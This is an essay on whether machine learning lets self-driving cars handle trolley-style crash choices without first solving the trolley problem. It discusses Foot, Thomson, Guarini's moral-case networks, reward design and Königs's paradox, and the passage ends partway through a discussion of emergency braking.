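# Can machines learn ethical judgement, and does that make the trolley problem worth solving?

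## The argument from machine learning and the objection to it

The trolley problem is the question of why people think it acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several in some situations and wrong in others, and whether any principle justifies the difference. Philosophers have argued about it since 1967. In the 2010s it also became a standard topic in discussions of self-driving cars, meaning vehicles that drive without a human ready to take over, at least in some places or conditions. Writers disagree over whether anyone building such a car needs an answer.

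In a typical case, a car is travelling too fast to stop, with five people standing in the road ahead and one pedestrian on the pavement to the side. The car will kill the five if it stays on course and the one if it swerves. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* describes this version, which comes from an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built to collect the public's answers. A human driver in that position has very little control over what happens. Basl and Behrends explain in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that software might have enough control, which is why many people think its makers should decide beforehand how the car will spread the harm. Here, "settling in advance" means deciding before deployment how a machine should act, or what it should give weight to, when harm is unavoidable.

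### Trolley cases and the trolley problem

The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original case in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless the court produces a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Most people say the driver should steer towards the one man, but most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

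One traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver does not aim at anyone's death. If the lone workman found a foothold in the tunnel and survived, the driver would have no reason to kill him, whereas the judge needs the innocent man dead. Foot once found this convincing but came to prefer an explanation based on duties. People have a strong duty not to injure others and a generally weaker duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone on either track and so should injure as few as possible. The judge would have to injure one man to aid five, and the driver's case does not show that this is allowed.

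The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that this explanation does not fit. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto the side track. Throwing the switch would kill one person, while doing nothing would let five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the passer-by must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought that a bystander may throw it. She compared this with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs, and with a footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man over the railing into its path. Everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing him would be wrong.

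Thomson's own answer relied on rights. The bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain exactly this exemption. Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a more recent collection of essays with the same title, that she later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch.

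A trolley case is a single situation in which harm is unavoidable and an agent chooses who bears it. Popular writing often calls any one such case a "trolley problem", but Lillehammer points out that the problem proper arises only when someone compares two cases in which the harms are equal and most people's judgements differ. The trolley problem is therefore the question of why people judge similar trolley cases differently and whether any principle justifies the difference. A verdict is a judgement that one option in a particular case is right, wrong or better than another. A principle is a general statement of what makes actions right or wrong, from which one can derive verdicts.

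The car with five people ahead of it is a trolley case, and on Foot's account a fairly easy one, because the car, like the tram, will injure someone whichever way it goes. But driving can also produce pairs of cases that seem to call for different answers. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a nearby self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the rider but deflect the skid. Accelerating would kill fewer people, but Keeling thinks that braking is permissible and that requiring the car to kill the rider would be too demanding. Anyone who agrees, but would have the first car swerve into the lone pedestrian, has to explain why the cases differ, which is the same task the trolley problem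 sets.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, took up trolley cases while self-driving cars were still experimental. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began with a runaway trolley, then discussed the driverless trains already running at airports and on the Copenhagen Metro. They asked whether such a train's software should take account of information that five workers were on one track and a child on the other.

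*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) described two ways to build a machine that could deal with such a choice. In top-down design, the builders write rules for the machine to follow. The rules might come from utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, or from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. In bottom-up design, the machine's behaviour comes from examples or feedback instead of written rules.

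Top-down design quickly runs into problems. Asimov based many stories on conflicts between just three laws. The principles that philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or no action at all, as Allen and colleagues note, and some require impossible calculations because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Wallach added that as machines operate in more varied settings, designers can no longer work out every possible course of action beforehand. Bottom-up design avoids this problem, but Wallach found it unclear what goal a machine that learns morality should have, or how anyone would define that goal usefully.

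The simplest form of machine learning to describe is learning from labels. Developers collect examples and attach an answer, called a label, to each one. For example, they might label a picture of a street "cyclist". A training program compares the model's output with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. For moral judgement, developers would label descriptions of crashes "acceptable" or "wrong".

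Learning from preferences uses comparisons instead of correct answers. People choose which of two outputs they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of output people pick. They then use its scores to train the original model. Much chatbot training works this way.

In learning from reward, a formula scores the software's actions. It might add points for progress along the road and subtract a large number for a collision. The software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and shifts towards the ones that earn more points. Basl and Behrends compare learning from labels and from reward to training a dog. Nobody can wire a dog's brain by hand to respond to the word "sit", so the trainer gets the dog to sit, gives it a treat, and repeats this until the dog sits on the command alone.

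A self-driving car can use learning at three stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, identifying one object as a car and another as litter. Learned models are central to this stage, according to Basl and Behrends. Prediction estimates where each road user will go next, and developers commonly train it on recordings of traffic. Planning selects the car's own path, so this stage would determine whether the car heads towards the five people or the one. Designs differ most in planning. Some planners search for the path that scores best under a formula that engineers wrote. Others imitate recorded human driving, and some systems use a single trained network to turn camera images into steering commands. A car can therefore combine learned perception with a planner that follows written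 rules, and an argument about learned judgement applies only partly to that car.

### The argument and the objection in steps

The case for leaving the trolley problem unsolved draws on the success of learning elsewhere. PBS uses the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so nobody could write out a reply to each. AlphaGo learned from millions of positions in real matches and then improved by playing against itself. Roads, too, will always throw up situations that no engineer foresaw. The argument goes like this:

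1. The situations in which a car cannot avoid harm vary too much for anyone to list them.
2. A machine trained on examples generalises, which means that it gives sensible outputs in cases that were not among the examples.
3. So a trained machine can respond to a new trolley case even though nobody gave it an answer beforehand.

Some people go further and conclude that nobody needs to solve the trolley problem for the machine. Beard comes close to this in *The problem with the trolley problem*, arguing that moral philosophers look for universal laws of behaviour, while modern AI continually improves its decisions by learning from its mistakes. Beard thinks the sensible course is to train cars to behave in ways that society can endorse, and that starting from philosophical first principles is very unlikely to achieve this. Beard also calls the trolley problem irrelevant to cars because cars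 have no intentions. This second reason is weaker, because Foot's explanation of the tram case relied on the duty not to injure people, and she carefully separated what someone does or allows from what they intend.

AlphaGo also helps to explain the objection. The rules of Go define winning, so its developers never had to decide what a good result was. Allen and colleagues made the same observation about chess, where a good program is simply one that wins, and contrasted it with morality, for which engineers have "no clear task specification". When a car must hit somebody, no rulebook defines a win, and someone has to supply a definition:

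1. Training needs a target, whether it consists of labels, people's choices or a reward formula.
2. Someone chooses that target before the car is on the road.
3. A better choice of target saves lives.
4. So finding the better choice is worth the effort.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the creators of the MIT game, raises a version of this worry in the PBS article. He compares learning machines to children and concludes that people have to be careful about how they teach the machines and who does the teaching.

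One can accept much of both arguments. A trained car may well respond to a crash that nobody imagined, and its response may still depend on what its developers rewarded. The two sides differ in what they assume about machine judgement. People who rely on the argument from machine learning assume that skill learned from ordinary examples carries over to rare and violent ones. They also assume that the car's response will be good enough to act on. This is a much stronger claim than that the car will respond at all, since any trained planner produces some path in any situation, even a terrible one.

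Those who press the objection assume that the target governs what the car does in a crash, and that people can tell a better target from a worse one. They must also assume that crashes involving a real choice happen often enough for the choice of target to affect how many people die. Many people doubt that preparing for such crashes is worthwhile. Basl and Behrends question whether designers should train for them at all, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that anyone who understands the mathematics behind the cars' learning will find many other design choices far more morally important.

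Neither side has to assume that the car is conscious or understands morality. Allen and colleagues, who disagreed about machine minds, set that question aside and asked only how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. In this dispute, "judgement" can just mean producing outputs that thoughtful people accept after examining them.

### What solving the trolley problem could mean

The amount of work the objection requires depends on what counts as a solution to the trolley problem. People use "solution" to mean a verdict on each case, a principle that explains the verdicts, or a public rule that people accept.

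No one can give a verdict on every possible case, for the reason given at the start of the argument from machine learning. But training only needs a sample that is large and varied enough for the model to fill in the rest. The people who supply the labels don't have to explain them, either. A model could learn that throwing the switch is acceptable and pushing the man is wrong from people who have no idea why. The objection is therefore easy to meet where people agree, since the work is mostly collecting answers. Where they disagree, someone still has to pick the label, and expertise may not help much, since Thomson herself changed her verdict on the bystander's case after 1985.

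A principle is far harder to come by. Foot and Thomson each proposed one, the philosopher Frances Kamm has proposed others, and the dispute continues. To justify that search on behalf of cars, the objector has to show that a car trained with the help of a principle would do better than a car trained on verdicts alone. The best reason to expect this comes from the way that planners can handle uncertainty. Keeling sets out the standard model. For each action *a* that is open to the car, the planner computes

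Σ p(ω) · u(*a*, ω)

where p(ω) is the probability that the world is in state ω, and u(*a*, ω) is the moral value of what happens if the car does *a* in that state. It then selects the action with the highest total. Better prediction improves the probabilities. It does nothing to fix the values, and Keeling's claim is that trolley cases help to find out what belongs in them.

The case of the skidding motorcyclist shows how much this can matter. Suppose the crowd has five people in it and every outcome is certain. If each death counts as −1, braking scores −5 and accelerating scores −1, so the car kills the rider. If a death that the car causes counts six times as much as one it fails to prevent, accelerating scores −6 and the car brakes. If the crowd is fifty people, the car accelerates again with the same multiplier, but verdicts about crowds of five, however many there are, don't settle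 whether it should. A principle that explained why killing is worse than letting die, and by how much, would settle the question. It could be useful without running on the car's computer. Keeling expects principles to guide the people who make design decisions, which is compatible with bottom-up design.

Choosing a public rule takes less theory and more politics, and would be done through surveys, consultation and legislation. "Brake hard and stay in lane" might be such a rule. People could accept it for different reasons, or because it is easy to predict, but it doesn't explain the footbridge case. Beard's proposal falls into this category, so Beard can dismiss the philosophers' trolley problem and still want someone to choose what cars learn.

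Philosophers dispute whether a public rule would be enough. Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling discusses, holds that people disagree too deeply about moral principles for any solution based on them to win broad acceptance, and that society needs a compromise instead. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is sufficient, because if the public settled on an immoral rule, there would be a moral reason to reject it. That seems right, and it means somebody still has to know enough about moral principles to recognise a bad rule when a majority likes it.

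## Whether ethical judgement can be learned from examples

The argument from machine learning works only if moral judgement is a skill that can be learned from cases. Several philosophers think that people learn it this way, and a few have designed or built small systems to test whether a machine could too.

### Morality without written rules

People who think ethical judgement can be learned from examples start from the claim that nobody can codify morality, meaning that no list of rules short enough to use would give the right verdict in every case. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a strong version of this claim, called particularism. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) summarises it as the view that there are no general moral principles and that acting morally does not consist of applying principles to cases.

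One reason for this view is that a feature's moral importance can change with context. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, gives the example of planning a killing. If bank robbers plan to kill tellers who offer no resistance, the planning makes the killing worse. But an army defending its country may plan its killing to stay within the laws of war, and that planning may make the killing less bad. A rule about planned killing would need an exception for the army, and other cases would soon require exceptions to that exception.

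If morality is like this, anyone who writes rules for a machine will leave something out. Yet people learn to tell right from wrong. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units whose connections change strength during training, might show how a learner could do this without moral rules. A machine that learned from cases would then have an advantage over one that followed a list of rules.

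In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland supports the same view with examples from animals. Lions cooperate to bring down a gazelle and then share the meat with only brief squabbles, although they have no language to state a rule in. This is good evidence that fairly orderly social behaviour doesn't need stated rules. It is weaker evidence about trolley cases, because lions face much the same hunt every time, whereas the argument from machine learning needs a skill that carries over to unfamiliar situations.

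Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, likens training an AI on examples to cultivating good character in a person. Its author had earlier criticised applying the trolley problem to people, who probably learn more from real choices like those they might face. If the comparison holds, a self-driving car could learn to drive considerately from ordinary traffic and would not need training on trolley problems.

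Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, designed a machine that looks for moral patterns in data about how people behave and develops its own dispositions instead of following rules. They combined neural networks with evolutionary computation, in which a program generates many candidates, keeps the best performers and varies them to make the next generation. Their example involves choosing whom to save in a lifeboat, and the input can indicate that the person choosing has taken a bribe. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the machine has to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, and its response to a new situation should be consistent with its training set. This is a modest standard, because the training set describes how people typically behave, including when they behave badly, as they often do.

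Few builders who start from an ethical theory have had their machines learn from examples. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) surveyed systems that put an ethical theory into practice and found only two based purely on particularism and none based purely on virtue ethics. They suspect that builders find general rules easier to encode. However, the survey left out systems that simply learn from data on ordinary people's opinions, so it understates how much builders rely on examples.

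### Guarini's network

One of the two particularist systems was a small neural network that Guarini (2006) used to explore Dancy's suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. Wallach (2007) describes the experiment in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*. Guarini trained the network on 22 short cases. For example, he labelled Jack killing Jill as permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved, and impermissible in one where Jack makes a lot of money. The network then classified another 38 cases fairly well.

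The network could also become biased against men or women unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same permissible and impermissible things in the training cases. No one had programmed it to treat sex as relevant, but sex happened to correlate with the labels, and the network had no way to distinguish that correlation from a morally relevant one.

Guarini concluded that a network might be able to classify cases but that reclassifying them would be harder. Reclassifying means changing a verdict on reflection, for example after comparing it with a similar case, as Thomson did when she changed her mind about the bystander. The network could not state a principle or give a rationale for its answers, which Guarini thought a more complete moral machine would need to do.

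In 2013 Guarini reported on a later version, called the Moral Case Classifier. It reads a case one phrase at a time, starting with who acts and whether that person kills someone or allows someone to die, followed by the motive or the consequences. After each phrase, it copies the activity of its 24 internal units into a working memory so that it can build up a representation of the whole case. The target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini found that the network learned much better when he supplied a target after each part of a case instead of only at the end.

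Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Some cases resembled an example from Thomson's work on abortion, in which a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set had four cases of each kind and the test set had 33 of each. The network classified all 66 test cases in line with his labels. It had learned to treat killing as worse than letting die, much as Foot does, without being given that distinction as a rule.

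Guarini then tried to work out what the network had learned. When he gave it just "Jack kills Jill", which was not a training case, it classified the case as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless filler and added that the agent gained freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. He inferred that killing counted against an action, that escaping a burden counted in its favour, and that killing weighed more when both were present. He calls such considerations contributory standards. Unlike an exceptionless rule against killing, a contributory standard allows other considerations, such as self-defence, to outweigh the killing.

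This result is awkward for Dancy, who rejects moral standards of every kind. Guarini had written no moral rules into the network, yet the best description of its behaviour involved something like weighted principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini doubts that neural networks support Dancy's view at all. Howard and Muntean are more sympathetic to particularism, and stress that the network managed without exceptionless principles. That milder conclusion is enough for the argument from machine learning, because a builder doesn't have to write down the weights if a network can find them.

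But Guarini's experiment was easier than driving in one important way, because the network received phrases that already distinguished killing from allowing to die. A car's sensors deliver positions and speeds, so another part of the system would first have to decide whether swerving into a pedestrian counts as killing and whether staying on course is merely failing to save. Only then could anything learned from Guarini's cases apply.

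### Reasons, opinions and right answers

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) agree that morality can't be codified but draw the opposite conclusion about machines. Their paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, is about weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that if no list of rules captures moral judgement, then judging must take some further ability, such as moral imagination or seeing a fact as a moral consideration, and that no robot could have such an ability.

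This argument is convincing against a machine that follows written moral rules, but much less so against one that has learned from cases. Guarini points out that a neural network does follow rules, such as the equation that sets each unit's activity, but these are not moral rules. A network could run entirely on arithmetic and still respond to features of a case that nobody could list.

Purves and colleagues' second objection is that a machine would not make its decisions for the right reasons, so they would be deficient in at least one respect even if they matched or surpassed those of good people. If two drivers brake for a child, one out of concern for the child and the other to protect the paintwork, most people think less of the second driver.

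The best reply is that the child survives either way. A decision can be flawed in one respect and still be better overall, and if cars without moral reasons killed fewer people than drivers with them, that would be a strong argument for the cars. But knowing someone's reasons also helps predict what they will do next. The second driver might not brake for a child if somebody else were paying for repairs. A trained machine can likewise give the right answers by relying on a feature that merely accompanied them in its training examples, as Guarini's network could with Jack and Jill.

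Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, accepts that his network cannot offer reasons to itself or anyone else. He suggests feeding what it has learned about the similarity of cases into a separate process that can reason about them. Such a process could have examined one case of killing to escape a burden. Although the network classified this case as impermissible, its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones, by the statistical measure Guarini used. A person who noticed this resemblance might reconsider the verdict, but the network had no means of doing so.

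Another objection is that a model trained on people's verdicts learns what people say rather than what is right. Talat and colleagues (2022) make this argument in criticising Delphi, a language model that answers moral questions. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that until about 150 years ago, people in large parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. A model trained on their verdicts would have learned to classify it as acceptable. Other sources of labels have problems too. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most of everyday morality, so a machine that followed only the law would be free to lie most of the time.

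One defence of learning from verdicts is that children also start with what other people say, and many grow up to reject some of it. Developers could also choose their labels more carefully, by asking what people would say if they knew the relevant facts and had nothing to gain. Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, reasoned this way about capital punishment, concluding that Americans would find it unacceptable if they were better informed. This method would remove some mistakes, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant and which influences on a verdict count as distortions, and those decisions need moral judgement that doesn't come from the labels.

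LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. Researchers compare machine-learning systems using benchmarks, which are sets of examples with a way of scoring answers. A benchmark for recognising pictures works because a picture labelled as a cat really does show a cat, but a moral dilemma is designed to have no correct answer. Philosophers use dilemmas to provoke intuitions, then change the details until the intuitions change, to find out which detail was responsible. They learn that if someone has certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. The score on a benchmark of dilemmas would measure agreement with the average person in a survey, and a company could use it to advertise its car as ethical.

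Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might answer that agreement with people is the best available measure. LaCroix grants this but replies that researchers often present measurements of opinion as results about ethics.

A stronger answer is that not all trolley cases are dilemmas in LaCroix's sense. Most people find Foot's tram case clear when they consider it by itself, and LaCroix cites surveys in which the vast majority would pull the switch. A test can include such clear cases, and it can also check a machine's consistency without assuming any answer to the hard ones. A car that would swerve towards a pedestrian with red hair but not towards one with brown hair is faulty, whatever the right answer to the original dilemma. LaCroix's objection therefore limits what a benchmark of dilemmas can establish, and it is decisive against treating majority opinion on divisive cases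 as the right answer.

### Two rules that fit the same cases

Even perfect labels can leave open what a machine should learn from them. Suppose that developers train a model only on switch cases, varying the number of people on each track, and that every label is correct. Two rules might explain the labels:

- The numbers rule: save the greater number.
- The means rule: save the greater number unless doing so uses someone as a means.

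In the footbridge case, the heavy man's body stops the trolley, so pushing him uses him as a means. Diverting the trolley in a switch case doesn't use anyone on the side track this way, because the trolley would miss the five even if that track were empty.

| Case | Saved | Killed | Uses someone as a means | Numbers rule | Means rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 5 | 1 | No | Permissible | Permissible |
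| Switch | 10 | 2 | No | Permissible | Permissible |
| Switch | 1 | 5 | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| Footbridge | 5 | 1 | Yes | Permissible | Wrong |

Both rules get every switch case right, however many the developers add, and they disagree about the footbridge. A very simple model shows what happens in training. Let it score each action as

*a* × (saved − killed) − *b* × *m*

where *m* is 1 if the action uses someone as a means and 0 if it doesn't. The model answers "permissible" when the score is above zero, and training adjusts *a* and *b* to reduce its errors. In every switch case *m* is 0, so *b* has no effect on the score and the labels give the training program no reason to change it. It keeps whatever value it started with. If that was zero, the model will approve of pushing the man. If it was more than four times *a*, the model will object. The answer to the footbridge case then depends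 on an arbitrary starting value.

Adding a footbridge case with the label "wrong" would raise *b* above 4*a*, but as with the skidding motorcyclist, cases with larger numbers would remain unsettled. Nor would it show that the label was given because the agent uses someone as a means. The agent also pushes someone, so a rule against pushing would fit just as well. To separate these two rules, the developers would need a case in which the agent uses someone as a means without pushing them. In one such case that the psychologist Joshua Greene has studied, the agent uses a switch to open a trapdoor and drop the heavy man onto the track.

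*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* compared several ways for a program to decide new dilemmas by matching them to earlier ones. All of them were likely to find the correct answer if the training set contained even one matching case. But it is hard to know which cases to include. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, and nobody could label them all for every number of victims. Recordings of ordinary driving won't supply the missing cases because, as LaCroix notes, crashes are rare in the data that such systems learn from.

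Philosophers working on the trolley problem have spent decades inventing pairs of cases that differ in one respect, and these are the cases that distinguish between competing rules. Trolley cases are therefore useful even to someone who expects a machine to learn ethical judgement from examples, which adds to Keeling's defence of them. They can be used this way before anyone has solved the trolley problem, provided their labels are worth learning.

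### Königs's paradox

The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that they are. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox made up of six statements, each of which seems hard to deny:

1. Sacrificing one person to save several is permissible in some cases, such as the switch.
2. It is impermissible in others, such as the footbridge.
3. So the two groups of cases differ in whether the sacrifice is permissible.
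4. The two groups do not differ in any way that matters morally.
5. If they do not differ in any way that matters morally, the sacrifice is permissible in both groups or in neither.
6. So it is permissible in both groups or in neither.

The third statement contradicts the sixth. The first two rest on verdicts about particular cases, while the fourth rests on a more general sense of what is morally relevant. The fifth is very plausible, so avoiding the contradiction means giving up either some of the verdicts or the claim that the cases are alike.

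An optimistic solution requires rejecting the fourth statement. This means identifying the principle behind people's verdicts and showing that it is plausible in its own right. If verdicts turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, people would stop trusting the verdicts rather than conclude that hair colour matters morally. Foot and Thomson were looking for an optimistic solution, and Königs agrees that one would be useful for self-driving cars. A principle that held for trolleys would probably also hold on roads, and designers could reject any rule for cars that conflicted with it.

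Königs thinks that no such solution is likely. Philosophers have proposed many principles, and others have soon found counterexamples to each. He also relies on Greene's trapdoor case. Most people say it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, but most say it is permissible to drop him through the trapdoor. It is very hard to see why the method of making him fall should matter so much. Königs therefore prefers a pessimistic solution, which keeps the fourth statement and gives up trusting the verdicts. He argues that crashes involving self-driving cars are similar enough to trolley cases that people should also distrust their intuitions about single crashes and rely on more general judgements instead.

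One might object that trolley cases confuse people because they are so artificial, and that realistic crashes would produce better intuitions. Königs replies that realism would add uncertainty and other road users' reactions, which people find hard to think about. He also defends general judgements even if they only summarise many intuitions about cases, because those cases come from the whole of moral life, and only a small part of it is in doubt.

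Particularists have a better objection. If morality can't be codified, philosophers would fail to find a short principle behind the verdicts even if every verdict were correct. Particularists expect that failure, so decades of it are not much evidence that people's intuitions are confused. The trapdoor case is harder for them to explain. They can say that pushing matters in some settings and not in others, but they would still have to make it believable that it matters in this one. Königs's conclusion is best supported where experiments have shown people responding to something they would themselves call irrelevant, and less well supported for trolley cases in general.

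### What this means for labels

A label on a crash case is a judgement about a single case, the kind of intuition that Königs distrusts. If most people approve of the trapdoor and condemn the push, a model trained on their answers will learn to rate pushing as worse, and the better it learns, the more closely it will reproduce their mistake. Collecting more answers averages out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share.

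Copying philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases would not be safe either. Königs lists many differences between these cases and car crashes. For example, the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while a car faces risks, and the bystander at the switch decides once, while a car's software will act in the same way repeatedly. Because some of these differences matter morally, a verdict about the footbridge almost never applies directly to a crash.

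Labels for ordinary driving are much better supported. Königs does not extend his distrust to morality as a whole, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find wide agreement among both experts and the public about what behaviour is acceptable in everyday situations. Developers can reasonably label passing too close to a cyclist as wrong. A car could learn a great deal from such labels, but in a crash it would have to extrapolate from everyday cases that are consistent with many different rules.

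Königs thinks designers should begin with general judgements. Some are uncontroversial, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more. He also finds it plausible, though less obvious, that people in cars should not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians, and that killing someone who is not taking part in traffic, such as a customer at a pavement café, is worse than killing someone who is. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, also advises engineers against simulating human moral psychology. He thinks this psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and that engineers should work on that problem directly. His answer draws on John Rawls's theory of justice and leads to the maximin principle, which favours the option whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad.

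But general judgements can conflict. If a car must hit either two passengers in another vehicle or one customer at the café, the number of deaths is a reason to hit the customer, while the passengers' involvement in traffic is a reason to hit them instead. Neither judgement comes with a weight. Königs accepts that such principles hold only when other things are equal and that applying them takes skill. People usually learn how much weight to give a consideration by looking at cases, so a designer who ignored every verdict about cases would have trouble setting the weights.

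It makes more sense to treat verdicts on crash cases as evidence than as answers to copy. Developers could collect the verdicts, find out which features of the cases they depend on, and discard those that depend on features nobody would defend, such as whether someone fell through a trapdoor. They could then train the model on the rest. This would still require some moral philosophy before training, but much less than fully solving the trolley problem would.

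## Whether a learning machine still needs answers in advance

Sorting people's verdicts before training makes sense only if moral answers can affect how a learning car behaves. Several writers doubt that answers to trolley cases can. They accept that somebody has to choose what a car learns from, but think the way engineers build cars leaves little use for those answers.

### Crash rules and learned driving

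The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases lend themselves to top-down design. Each case describes an agent who considers two options and picks one, perhaps by applying a principle, so the obvious way to use the answer is to write it into the car as a rule. But by then bottom-up design, in the form of neural networks, had become prominent in AI, so philosophers who worked out rules for crashes might be producing something engineers could not use. Keeling quotes Himmelreich's warning of "a risk of a discontinuity of approaches between ethics and engineering".

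Gurney's law review article *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016) took the approach that Himmelreich had in mind. It examines the "crash-optimization algorithm", which determines who or what a car hits. Gurney knew that many experts expected ethical robots to need a mixture of top-down and bottom-up design, but analysed only the top-down kind, asking whether a programmer could give a car each of several ethical theories. A commandment against killing doesn't help when the car must kill someone, and a list of virtues such as courage and patience gives a programmer little idea of where the car should steer. That left utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's duty-based ethics as the main candidates.

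Even a simple rule is hard to get right. In one of Gurney's examples, a drowsy driver lets a school bus drift into the path of a self-driving car on a narrow bridge. The car can hit the bus or drive off the bridge, killing its only occupant. If the bus is full of children, Gurney thinks driving off the bridge will probably do less harm. If the bus is carrying only its driver, a collision might injure people without killing anyone, and sacrificing the car's occupant would probably be a mistake. A rule to always avoid school buses would get the second case wrong, and a rule based on the number of passengers would work only if the car could count them.

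Heather Roff, writing for Brookings in 2018, explained how a car that learns from reward would deal with the road instead. Roff expected such cars to use a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car never knows the full state of the world, because its sensors have a limited range, objects block their view, and things move while the computer is processing the readings. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. A policy assigns an action to each belief. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

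r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Roff illustrates this with a tired academic who has a paper to finish. A nap brings an immediate reward, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early brings more sleep overall. Someone with enough experience of both will choose the coffee.

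Unlike the bystander, who makes one decision and knows what will follow, a car like this makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities. Roff adds that the car might need hundreds or thousands of practice runs to learn what to do in a trolley case, and would learn partly by making mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a flying robot crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate, but no one would let a car learn about pedestrians this way. Simulation would remove the danger, but the designers would still have to specify what counts as the right action, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

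Roff offers this as a reason to stop discussing the trolley problem, but it is also the main premise of the objection to relying on machine learning. According to that objection, a person has to choose the target before the machine can learn anything. An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter, even in ordinary driving. A car approaching a crossing estimates a 2 percent chance that a pedestrian will step out. If it slows down, it loses 1 point for the delay. If it keeps its speed and the pedestrian steps out, it will hit them and lose the points set as the penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 20 points, the car loses an average of 0.4 points by keeping its speed, so it learns not to slow down. With a penalty of 100 points, it loses an average of 2 points, so it learns to slow down. Whoever picked the penalty has therefore decided how the car will treat pedestrians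 at crossings, even though nobody wrote a rule about them.

This example fits Himmelreich's view that crossings and left turns deserve more attention than trolley cases, partly because every car with the same software will repeat the same choice at every crossing. He also doesn't think engineers can avoid the choice by having cars copy human drivers. Studies have found that drivers' willingness to give way varies with the pedestrian's age and race, and a car that imitated those drivers would discriminate too. His criticism therefore counts against writing crash rules for a learning car, but not against making moral decisions before training it.

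### Whether cars will face trolley cases

Himmelreich also doubts that trolley cases will happen on real roads. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to choose who is harmed. A slow car may have time to choose, but then the possible harms are unlikely to be equal. A pedestrian might die if the car goes straight on, while a passenger might only be injured if it hits a wall. A car going fast enough to kill either of them probably has too little control to choose. Mechanical failure doesn't produce a trolley case either, because a car that has lost its brakes may well have lost other systems too. Himmelreich presents this as a worry, since the answer depends on engineering facts that a philosopher can't settle.

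Davnall is more confident in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, which draws on research into how vehicles move to argue that the best response to every such case in the real world is the car's best emergency stop. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second. If someone steps out 6 metres ahead, full braking will cut the speed of the impact to about 35 km/h. Tyres have limited grip, and turning uses some of the grip needed for braking, so a car that swerves is likely to hit the next thing in its way at a higher speed.

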